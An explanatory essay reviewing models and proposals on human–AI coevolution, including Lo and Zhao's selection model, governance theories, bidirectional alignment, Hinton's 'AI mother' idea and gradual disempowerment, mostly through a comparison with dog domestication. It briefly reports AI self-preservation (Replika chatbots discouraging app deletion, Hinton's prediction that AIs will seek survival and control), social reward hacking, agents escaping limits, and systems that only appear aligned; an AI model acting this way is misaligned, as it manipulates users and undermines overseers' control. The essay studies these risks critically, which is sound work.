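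The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage, such as a family of models from one company. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either spends everything it earns on making more copies, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed, or gives up some of its earnings to provide a service to people, which they call aligned. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "aligned" because it covers giving up earnings to help people but leaves out what people intend.

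Instances of one lineage share the same trained model and often the same computers, so a single failure can affect all of them. Such groups can be large; OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. After a failure, or shock, an instance reproduces only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that an AI generation brings a shock |
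| c | Cost of alignment, as a share of an instance's normal earnings |
| s | Targeting accuracy: the probability that people support an aligned instance (they support a self-directed one with probability 1 − s) |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities |
| B | Reward from people in normal times, as a share of normal earnings |
| hH | Human restoration capacity: copies that people's help adds after a shock |
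| hA | AI restoration capacity: copies that survive a shock without people's help |

If a self-directed instance produces m copies in a normal generation without any reward, the average instance leaves the following number of copies.

| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s × hH + hA | m × (1 − c + s × B) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) × hH + hA | m × (1 + (1 − s) × B) |

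In a normal generation, an aligned instance gains r × B from better-targeted rewards and loses c. So if

r × B ≥ c,

alignment costs nothing overall in normal times and is an advantage after a shock, and selection favours lineages in which every instance is aligned. With c at 0.20 and s at 0.80, r is 0.60, and the reward has to be at least a third of normal earnings. If people can't tell the two kinds apart, s is 0.5, r is zero, and no reward is large enough. Lo and Zhao compare the condition to Hamilton's rule, by which helping relatives evolves when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Targeting accuracy takes the place of relatedness.

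Alignment can still spread when people give no rewards and only restore systems after shocks, because it works as insurance. The simplest case has perfect targeting and an AI that can't restore itself. If a share f of a lineage is aligned, only that share survives a shock, and in normal generations the lineage loses f × c of its output. Populations grow by multiplication, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

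p × ln(f × hH) + (1 − p) × ln(m × (1 − f × c)).

This is highest when p ÷ f = (1 − p) × c ÷ (1 − f × c), which simplifies to f = p ÷ c. A lineage with no aligned instances grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out.

When people make mistakes (but s is still above 0.5) or the AI can partly restore itself, the favoured share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r,

or 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. The second term allows for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, and the third for restoration that the lineage manages by itself. Both make the insurance less valuable. The table uses p = 0.10 and c = 0.20, so the first term is 0.50.

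| Targeting accuracy s | hA/hH | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0 |

Even when people never make a mistake and the AI depends on them completely, selection favours helping people only half the time. When people's accuracy is about 0.74 or below, selection favours no help at all.

### How much alignment people need

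Alignment could persist and still be too rare to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it:

human growth = γ + Λ × (f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋).

Here γ is growth without AI, β₊ and β₋ are the strengths of the benefit and the harm, and Λ increases with the number of AI instances per person. As AI becomes very common, human growth stays positive only if f is above a certain level. That level is 0.32 in the simulations, but this number results from the values chosen for the other quantities and is not a measurement.

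By that standard, the 0.20 in the first row of the table is too low, so the human population shrinks as AI spreads. But the AI in that row can't restore itself, so people don't go extinct. With fewer people to carry out repairs, each shock destroys more of the AI population. The harm to people then decreases, and they recover until AI becomes numerous again. In this model, AI's complete dependence on people prevents human extinction but not repeated declines in the human population.

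Another set of simulations gave the AI some ability to restore itself and set targeting accuracy at 0.98. The aligned share started below 0.32, but AI was still too scarce to do much harm, so the human population grew. This growth increased human restoration capacity and therefore alignment. The number of AI instances was also growing, however, which made any shortage of alignment more harmful. Lo and Zhao ran the simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only the random shocks. People prevailed in 52 per cent of runs, meaning that the aligned share passed 0.32 within ten human generations. After that, both populations could keep growing.

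Shocks helped people by slowing the growth of AI. One run in which people prevailed had five shocks in the first human generation, while a run in which they declined had one.

The 52 per cent figure is specific to these settings. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the case with no rewards and no self-restoration, the aligned share was high enough for people in only 2.4 per cent of them. A normal-time reward of 0.20 raised this to 36.4 per cent. These results suggest that, in this model, people would do better to reward helpful systems all the time than to rely on rescuing them after failures. The percentages are not probabilities of survival, since nobody knows how likely the combinations are.

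### How the arrangement can unravel

Selection can also destroy the conditions that made alignment worthwhile. This can happen when a lineage is able to spend its earnings on repairing itself instead of on helping people, who restore it in return. Each unit spent on helping people brings r × hH ÷ c units of restoration, which is three units when s is 0.80, c is 0.20 and hH is 1. If a unit spent on self-repair yields more than three, selection favors only self-repair and the aligned share drops to zero. The bacteria that began to make their own isoleucine escaped dependence in a similar way.

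Alignment can disappear even if the AI gets no better at repairing itself. Suppose people can carry out only a fixed amount of restoration. As the number of AI instances grows, each gets less of it, so hH falls and hA/hH rises. If the AI population can grow without human help, the aligned share eventually reaches zero and stays there.

The human side can fail as well. People have to work out which systems are helping them, and this takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the resulting alignment, those who make no effort do better than those who do. In the model, the advantage of people who target their support over people who don't is

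κ × Λ × f × β₊ − cost of targeting,

where κ is the share of the benefit that only the first group receives. If κ is zero, targeting dies out, and alignment goes with it. If κ is larger, targeting can persist, but only once enough people are already doing it, because a few careful people can't make alignment worthwhile for an AI lineage. This resembles the tipping point that Jäger and colleagues found, except that their hosts gain directly from their own discrimination and have less reason to leave it to others.

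People may also become too dependent on AI to influence it. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who keep the skills to manage without AI have fewer children in normal times, but are the only ones to have any when AI fails. Selection then favours independence in a share of people equal to the probability that AI fails in a given human generation, divided by the fraction by which independence reduces the number of children in normal times. If AI fails in one generation in 20 and independence reduces the number of children by a quarter, a fifth of people stay independent. This share shrinks as AI becomes more reliable, which Lo and Zhao compare to gradual disempowerment, the idea that people may lose influence little by little as they rely more on AI.

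For now, people can restrict systems that don't help them. However, if evaluations are imperfect, severe penalties can favour systems that only appear aligned or that escape human control. Any alignment that restrictions produce may also fade once people lift them. If people then treat all systems alike, shocks are rare and fully aligned instances produce 5 per cent fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of its previous value within 50 AI generations (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

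### Governance as a built-in stabiliser

Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (2026) is more optimistic about institutions. It proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which laws, monitoring and the power to reverse decisions keep the relationship beneficial to both sides. Chakraborty claims only that lasting cooperation has similar requirements in nature and with AI, not that AI is literally another species.

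The model gives every state of society a score that rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and falls with conflict. It then assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest. With a single variable x in place of the many in the paper, the equation is

rate of change of x = b − a × x − ν × x³,

where b is outside support, ν limits runaway growth, and

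a = self-regulation + governance + conflict penalty − mutual benefit.

If *a* is positive, the right-hand side of the first equation falls steadily as *x* rises, so there is exactly one resting point, and society reaches it from any starting point. Chakraborty proves the corresponding result for the full model, and also that more governance makes the condition easier to meet. The second result holds because the equation adds governance to *a*. The model therefore assumes that governance stabilises society, so the proof can't be evidence that it does. Stability also isn't the same as a good outcome, since stronger mutual benefit reduces *a* and so makes the condition harder to meet.

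Chakraborty's proofs assume that a society always moves towards a higher score. Such a society can't cycle, so the assumption rules out the repeated booms and collapses in Lo and Zhao's simulations. The proofs also treat governance as a fixed quantity that costs nobody anything, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model people have to pay for oversight and may stop doing so.

Chakraborty also ran simulations of a simpler version in which governance can change.

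| Governance | Coexistence index | AI domination index |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0 |

Excessive governance prevented domination but held back AI development so much that neither side gained much. In another test, 52.5 per cent of a grid of starting points led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a state of little benefit. The coexistence figure isn't comparable with Lo and Zhao's similar 52 per cent, which is a share of random histories from a single start. Because these simulations have several end states, the proof of a single resting point doesn't cover them. Chakraborty describes them as tests of the model's internal consistency, not as measurements of real societies.

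### Are AI systems under natural selection?

Lo and Zhao's model is more informative about how mutual dependence might fail, but its results rely on assumptions that may not hold for real AI systems. One assumption is that instances of a lineage choose independently whether to help people, so the lineage can reduce its risk by having some instances help and others not. Real copies of an AI model are nearly identical and may all respond to a situation in the same way. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which every instance of a lineage does the same thing in each generation, and the mixture disappears. With p at 0.10, c at 0.20 and no self-restoration, a targeting accuracy of 0.80 then gives an aligned share of 0 instead of 0.20, and perfect accuracy gives a share of 1 instead of 0.50.

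Lo and Zhao also know of no recorded shock in which failures destroyed every instance people did not restore, so they have no estimate of p. In their model, people restore instances one at a time according to how each behaved, whereas a company that repairs a faulty AI model normally repairs every copy at once. People could still favour one company's models over another's, but that targeting is less precise.

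Another problem is that the simulations behind the 52 per cent assume that the AI population adopts the favoured share immediately. In a separate test with different settings, selection typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to that share. That is longer than the ten generations in which people won or lost. The model also treats the human types as heritable, but human genes change too slowly to keep pace with AI, so if people do stop checking which systems help them, the cause will be habit, cost or politics.

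The most important assumption is that natural selection acts on AI systems. Selection requires individuals to differ, to pass on their differences to offspring, and to reproduce more or less because of them. AI systems meet these requirements loosely. Models differ, new models inherit code, data and sometimes the outputs of older ones, and the successful ones get more computing power. But AI companies, unlike wolves, design most of the variation in their models, can deliberately remove a trait from the next version, and can copy a good idea from a competitor. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that these companies may alter how selection works, but leave this out of their mathematical model.

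Competition between companies could still produce similar results. If a company that pays for safeguards loses customers and investment to one that doesn't, products without the safeguards will spread, even if nobody at either company wants that. The model is therefore more convincing as a description of pressures on companies and their products than as a forecast about AI systems that reproduce by themselves. It would apply more directly if AI systems obtained their own computing power and copied themselves.

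Selection by companies would also change c, the amount an AI loses by helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping always uses up resources that could have gone into making copies. The paper on plants and fungi objects to this kind of assumption in models of mutualism because it gives partners an incentive to cheat under all conditions. In that paper's simulations, under many conditions neither partner could gain at the other's expense. A commercial chatbot earns its computing power by being useful to customers, so c may be zero or negative for much of what it does. Selection would then favour helping people even without shocks or special rewards.

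This works only to the extent that customers can recognise what helps them. People may keep returning to a chatbot that does them no good, so s may be closer to 0.5 than an estimate from sales figures would be.

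## Arguments for and against the comparison with AI

People and AI systems already change each other, and advocates of two-way alignment want researchers to plan for the changes on both sides. Some want users to learn more about AI, while Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, wants humanity to stop trying to be in charge. None of the main proposals relies on the history of dogs, so the comparison with domestication must be tested separately.

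### Adapting to AI without adopting its goals

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed 411 papers selected from 34,213 publications. They concluded that researchers mostly treat alignment as static and one-way, and proposed a framework with two halves. In "aligning AI to humans", developers find out what people value, then train, customise and evaluate systems to match. In "aligning humans to AI", people learn how the systems work, judge when to trust them, check them for bias and change how they do their jobs.

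Shen and colleagues use the second phrase for the ways people adapt to AI, which include deciding not to use it for some tasks and auditing systems after their release. They don't mean that people should take on the system's goals, though the phrase sounds that way. Someone who discounts a chatbot's praise after learning that it flatters its users has adapted to AI in this sense, and so has a government that regulates AI.

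Some of the studies in the review show why fitting a system to people once isn't enough. In one, explanations that AI developers considered effective didn't help people find the AI's errors. In another, people who wrote with an AI assistant changed how they wrote and how they thought about writing, which created new requirements for the next assistant. Shen and colleagues want researchers to give equal emphasis to adapting AI to people and helping people adapt to AI. A review of the literature can show that researchers have neglected one of these, but not that it matters as much as the other.

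The idea has since gained support. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop called *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* in 2025, and the team's position paper that year put more weight on how whole societies adapt. Shen and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio are among the organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems*, due on 11 December 2026.

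### Relationships that change what people want

Developers usually assume that a person's goals stay the same while a system is learning them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that this assumption fails once someone feels they have a relationship with the system. The relationship can change both the preferences the system is trying to satisfy and the person's judgement of its replies, which is supposed to correct its mistakes. A man who grows fond of a chatbot may come to want longer conversations and rate its replies more generously.

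Kirk and colleagues call the main danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, a chatbot's flattery or affection brings longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's well-being, even if nobody intends this. Chatbots from the companion service Replika have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

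People can respond socially to very simple technology. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work for months on ELIZA, a basic 1960s chatbot, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. This is similar to what the hijacking explanation proposes about the bond with dogs, that the right signals are enough to trigger social responses people already have.

Under the proposal, developers would have to do more than users. For example, a system might make its help slightly harder to get so that people keep practising a skill. Users would need tools that show them how a relationship with an AI is changing them, so they can recognise changes they wouldn't endorse. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of mind from one the AI has improperly caused.

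### AI as a mother

Hinton proposes a much bigger change in the human role. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he predicted that capable AI systems would soon try to stay alive and get more control, and that people would fail to keep them submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me" (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

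Geoffrey Hinton's proposal would require AI to care more about people than about itself. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that one of his later slides described an AI that wants humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". People would also have to accept a carer they couldn't dismiss. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can sack an assistant but not their mother.

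But mothers respond to a baby's cry because, over a long history, those who ignored it left fewer descendants, not because the baby is clever. AI has no such history, so developers would have to produce the response deliberately, and Hinton said he didn't know how. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, also reports two other views from the conference. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, objected that nobody should give up human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred forming collaborative relationships with AI to instilling human values in it. His view is closer to Shen's proposal.

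In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) built a small version of the proposal, in which one neural network, the "mother", trains another, the "child". In the simulation, people get thirsty and ask for water, which is sometimes poisoned. The child also has a separate rewarding task, which Balogh compares to a video game, and must interrupt it in time to help. The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how well the action avoids harm to others. A separate rule then blocks any action that scores below 0.5 if a better one is available.

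The block turns out to be essential. Suppose the child instead multiplied the value of each action by its score. Bringing clean water scores 1 and leaving the person thirsty scores 0.2, so in a simplified one-step choice the child would neglect the person whenever its own task was worth more than

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

times as much as helping. If a rule blocks neglect altogether, no reward is large enough to buy it. In tests after further training, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

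That supports the claim that a system can keep caring while its other rewards grow, at least in a tiny world with a protected rule. Hinton also expects that a caring AI would not want to remove its own instinct to care, but Balogh has no general result on this. The experiments also didn't test a child more capable than its mother.

Hinton doesn't rely on maternal instincts alone. In October 2026, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

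### Do people owe AI anything?

People might adapt to AI by treating it better, as well as by learning to use it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. Business Standard's article *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) explains that the ban applies only in extreme cases. Users may still get frustrated with a model, explore dark themes in fiction or do research. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake.

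Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026). He thinks models will become very hard to control if developers tell them in training that their welfare matters.

Suleyman's point about control could be right even if AI can suffer. But his point is about what developers teach models, so it doesn't apply directly to a ban on cruelty by users. A company could forbid cruelty without training its models to value themselves, although later models might learn about the ban from news stories in their training data. Developers could test his prediction by training two models that differ only in whether they are told their welfare matters, then comparing how they respond to correction or shutdown.

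The comparison with dogs doesn't help much in judging whether an AI model is conscious. We have good reason to think dogs feel pain because they are mammals with nervous systems like ours, and an AI model has no such similarity to us. A model's apparent willingness to serve wouldn't settle what people owe it either. Palmer's objection to contracts with animals applies here too, since companies have trained the model to accept their terms.

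| Proposal | What AI would change | What people would change | Who could overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Fit the values of different people and groups | Knowledge, trust and working habits | People could audit, regulate or reject AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | Support long-term well-being over short-term approval | Awareness of how the relationship affects them | Users could reject influences they don't endorse |
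| Hinton | Care more about people than about itself | Accept dependence | People couldn't dismiss the AI |
| Anthropic's ban | Nothing | Stop extreme cruelty | The company sets the rule for users |

### Writers who start from domestication

Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, suggests that power and stability in a relationship depend on how well each side predicts the other. People have generally predicted their domestic animals better than the animals have predicted them. Loewith writes that AI is "the first entity which may be able to predict us" better than we can predict it.

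The history of dogs gives this hypothesis only partial support. Nicaraguan hunters often can't tell what their dogs are chasing, yet they control much of the dogs' lives. Prediction gives power mainly to those who can act on it. A chatbot that can predict which reply will keep someone talking can also send that reply, so Loewith's concern is more serious for AI than for an unusually perceptive dog.

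In their 2025 paper *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg go further and suggest that people and AI might come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on the two as a unit. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises a similar possibility for human-AI pairs, and warns that the pressures on them could become "increasingly opaque to human values".

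Dogs are a poor model for a merger between people and AI because dogs and people still reproduce separately, and Ice Age dogs passed from one human population to another. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, would be a better model because they now reproduce only inside their hosts. For people and AI to form such a unit, successful pairs would have to pass on the person's traits and the AI's together, so a child would have to inherit a parent's AI system as reliably as the parent's genes.

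Ordinary natural selection on people requires much less. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considered how AI might alter it, including through friendships and intimate relationships. If companion chatbots affected who had children, and the traits involved were partly heritable, human genes would change over generations. Those changes need not benefit people, and they would be much too slow to help them adapt to the next few AI models.

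*The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence*, a Substack essay by daveshap, makes the most direct comparison with dogs. It likens a base model, which has learned only to predict text, to a wolf. It argues that further training and competition for customers then domesticate the model, because people keep the models that are useful, cheap, fast and willing to help. "We are the breeder," the essay concludes. On this view, each generation of models should be slightly more capable and slightly tamer than the last, so that a dangerous break with human wishes never comes.

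Repeated use and correction give developers chances to find problems, and rival systems might limit the damage from any one of them. But the essay overstates how secure the result is, even for dogs. It claims nothing pushes dogs out of their orientation towards humans, but dingoes descend from domestic dogs and now sustain themselves in the wild. It also claims the control problem never appears in AI, but Constantin mentions a case in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

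In the essay, the key trait of a domesticated AI is that it "wants to be used". Customers can observe whether a system helps them, but not what it wants. Lo and Zhao's model also defines alignment only by an AI's behaviour and leaves out its internal objectives. A dog that behaves well only while its owner is watching would pass a test based on observed behaviour.

### From dogs to AI, step by step

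An argument that uses dogs as a precedent for two-way alignment needs roughly these steps.

1. *Dogs and people adapted to each other.* This is true if learned habits count. Dogs also changed genetically, but nobody has found a human genetic variant that spread because of them.
2. *Both gained.* Dogs became very numerous. People gained meat and other help in some places, but researchers haven't shown that they left more descendants as a result.
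3. *People gained partly because they adapted.* This is likely for working dogs. Hunters in Vanuatu, for instance, have learned to read their dogs unusually well.
4. *People and AI resemble people and dogs in the ways that matter.* Both relationships involve feedback, but companies design AI, own it and can replace a model within months.
5. *Adapting to each other will therefore benefit people and make AI serve them better.* This doesn't follow from one favourable case, and the chatbot trials found both benefits and harms.
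6. *Alignment should therefore be two-way.* Even a real benefit would have to outweigh the costs, and someone would have to decide which human changes were acceptable.

An argument can be weak even if each of its steps is plausible. Suppose each of steps 2 to 6 has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that they all hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Choosing dogs as the precedent also biases the test, because they are the best-loved outcome of two-way adaptation, which is also common in relationships that nobody would want to copy. House mice and rats adapted to people, and people responded with traps, poison and cats, but the relationship remained hostile. Aboriginal Australians and dingoes adapted to each other's company for a long time without producing a new domestic population in most of the continent.

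Even if this argument fails, there is a simpler case for two-way alignment that doesn't depend on dogs. People will adapt to AI whether or not anyone plans it, some of those adaptations will hurt them, and researchers can influence which ones occur. Shen and Kirk reason in much the same way. This case justifies studying how people adapt to AI, but it doesn't imply that people should change as much as AI does.

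### Companies are not campfires

Wolves lived independently before any of them fed near people, whereas a chatbot exists only because a company chose its training data, trained it and decided to release it. The scavenging account therefore seems the wrong precedent, and describing AI as something that wandered into human society leaves out the people responsible for it.

A defender of the comparison can reply that companies don't plan everything. Users' ratings can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one, just as early dog keepers could change a population by feeding their favourites. But a company can withdraw a flattering model, as OpenAI did, so AI development is closer to pedigree breeding than to the domestication of wolves at a camp. Kennel clubs have written breed standards since the nineteenth century, although the essay on domestication claims that nobody specified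 what a dog should be.

Dog breeding is a less comforting precedent. Buyers liked flat faces, and breeding for them left pugs and bulldogs with trouble breathing. When companies train a chatbot to be charming, they may harm the buyer instead.

Competition does not reliably make AI tamer, either. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that rivalry between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. The Substack essay starts from much the same Darwinian reasoning and reaches the opposite conclusion. Selection alone supports neither conclusion, because the outcome depends on what buyers reward and whether they can detect deception. Hendrycks therefore wants developers to design AI agents' motivations carefully, and wants institutions that encourage cooperation.

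### Adaptation or capture

Some human adaptation to AI would make it look better aligned without improving it. If a news app gradually conditions its readers to prefer short, angry stories, which are easy to supply, they may become more satisfied while learning less about the world. Archer makes a similar complaint about pets, which people love and care for somewhat to their own disadvantage. An AI company has a stronger motive to produce such changes than dogs do, because it can measure what keeps people coming back and profit from it.

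Shen and colleagues can answer that their framework trains people to resist capture. A user who understands how recommendations work and audits them is harder to manipulate. They also explicitly warn against treating revealed preferences, the ones people show by their behaviour, as a guide to what is good for people. People prefer some things that harm them, and their preferences adapt to what is available.

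Education won't fully protect people, however. In the experiment with moving dots, people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. Kirk and colleagues therefore want systems that flag harmful patterns early, and ask whether users would endorse a change if they were aware of it. Endorsement is a better standard than satisfaction, but a person whose values have already shifted may endorse the shift. Researchers can partly address this by asking people, before they use the system, which changes they would welcome, and by later comparing them with people who didn't use it.

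### People in the dog's place

In most comparisons with domestication, people are the owners and AI is the dog. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how the positions could reverse without AI turning hostile or suddenly becoming much more capable. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human workers, soldiers and citizens. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it.

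The result might be comfortable, like the life of a well-kept pet, but people would no longer direct it. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse fears that they would lose practical knowledge and also some of their sense of what matters to them. People learn what matters to them partly by putting vague worries into words, making promises and repairing broken ones, and they get less practice if AI writes their messages and arranges their commitments.

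The usual reply is that good care doesn't have to make anyone passive. Rousse draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing independence instead of aiming for a fixed result. An AI could help a student express an argument without writing the essay. But most human parents raise children who will take over from them, whereas the babies in Hinton's analogy would never grow up to equal their mothers. People who kept dogs had no need to make them independent, and they made many breeds more dependent.

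*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. Lost jobs and weakened institutions might, before that process is complete, provoke resistance or disrupt the investment that AI depends on. This makes a smooth decline less certain but doesn't remove the danger, because the disruption could itself do harm and might come after people have lost the skills to manage without AI.

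For now people hold much of the power, since AI companies need their money, labour and permission. Dingoes regained their independence because they could still hunt and had plenty of prey. To remain able to do without an AI system, people would similarly have to maintain the skills, staff and equipment to replace it, even when this seemed wasteful.

### Whose values prevail

An AI system and its user may adapt to each other so well that they become more dangerous to everyone else, much as a guard dog can suit its owner perfectly and still bite the neighbour. The Substack essay predicts that military customers will select models that never refuse a lawful request, while other customers will select for different traits. It treats this variety as a safeguard, but the people an army uses such a model on have no part in selecting it.

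Even between one person and one system, agreement reveals little about who gave way. Suppose a person's position on some question starts at 0 and the system's at 1. In every round, the person moves a fraction a of the remaining distance towards the system, and developers move the system a fraction b towards the person. If these fractions stay the same, the two end up at

a ÷ (a + b).

| Person moves (a) | System moves (b) | Gap left after 20 rounds | Where they end up |
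|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 12% | 0.1, near the person's starting position |
| 5% | 5% | 12% | 0.5, halfway |
| 9% | 1% | 12% | 0.9, near the system's starting position |

A test that measured only the gap would give all three relationships the same score. The side that adjusts faster gives up more, as in the Red King model when both sides start by refusing to concede.

Advocates can reply that they want AI to follow human values, not simply to meet people in the middle. Shen and colleagues make those values the goal and want AI to reflect many groups, including people who don't use it but may be affected by it. They also acknowledge that it is hard to decide who selects the principles. One way to limit how much people adapt would be to ask them to update their knowledge and skills but not their values. A doctor, for example, would learn when a diagnostic system makes mistakes without coming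 to care less about the patients it serves badly.

In practice, that boundary is hard to maintain because new habits can change what people care about, as they did for people who wrote with an AI assistant. The company that makes the system also sets b through training and influences a through design. A user and a chatbot may therefore converge on a view that suits the company better than it suits the user.
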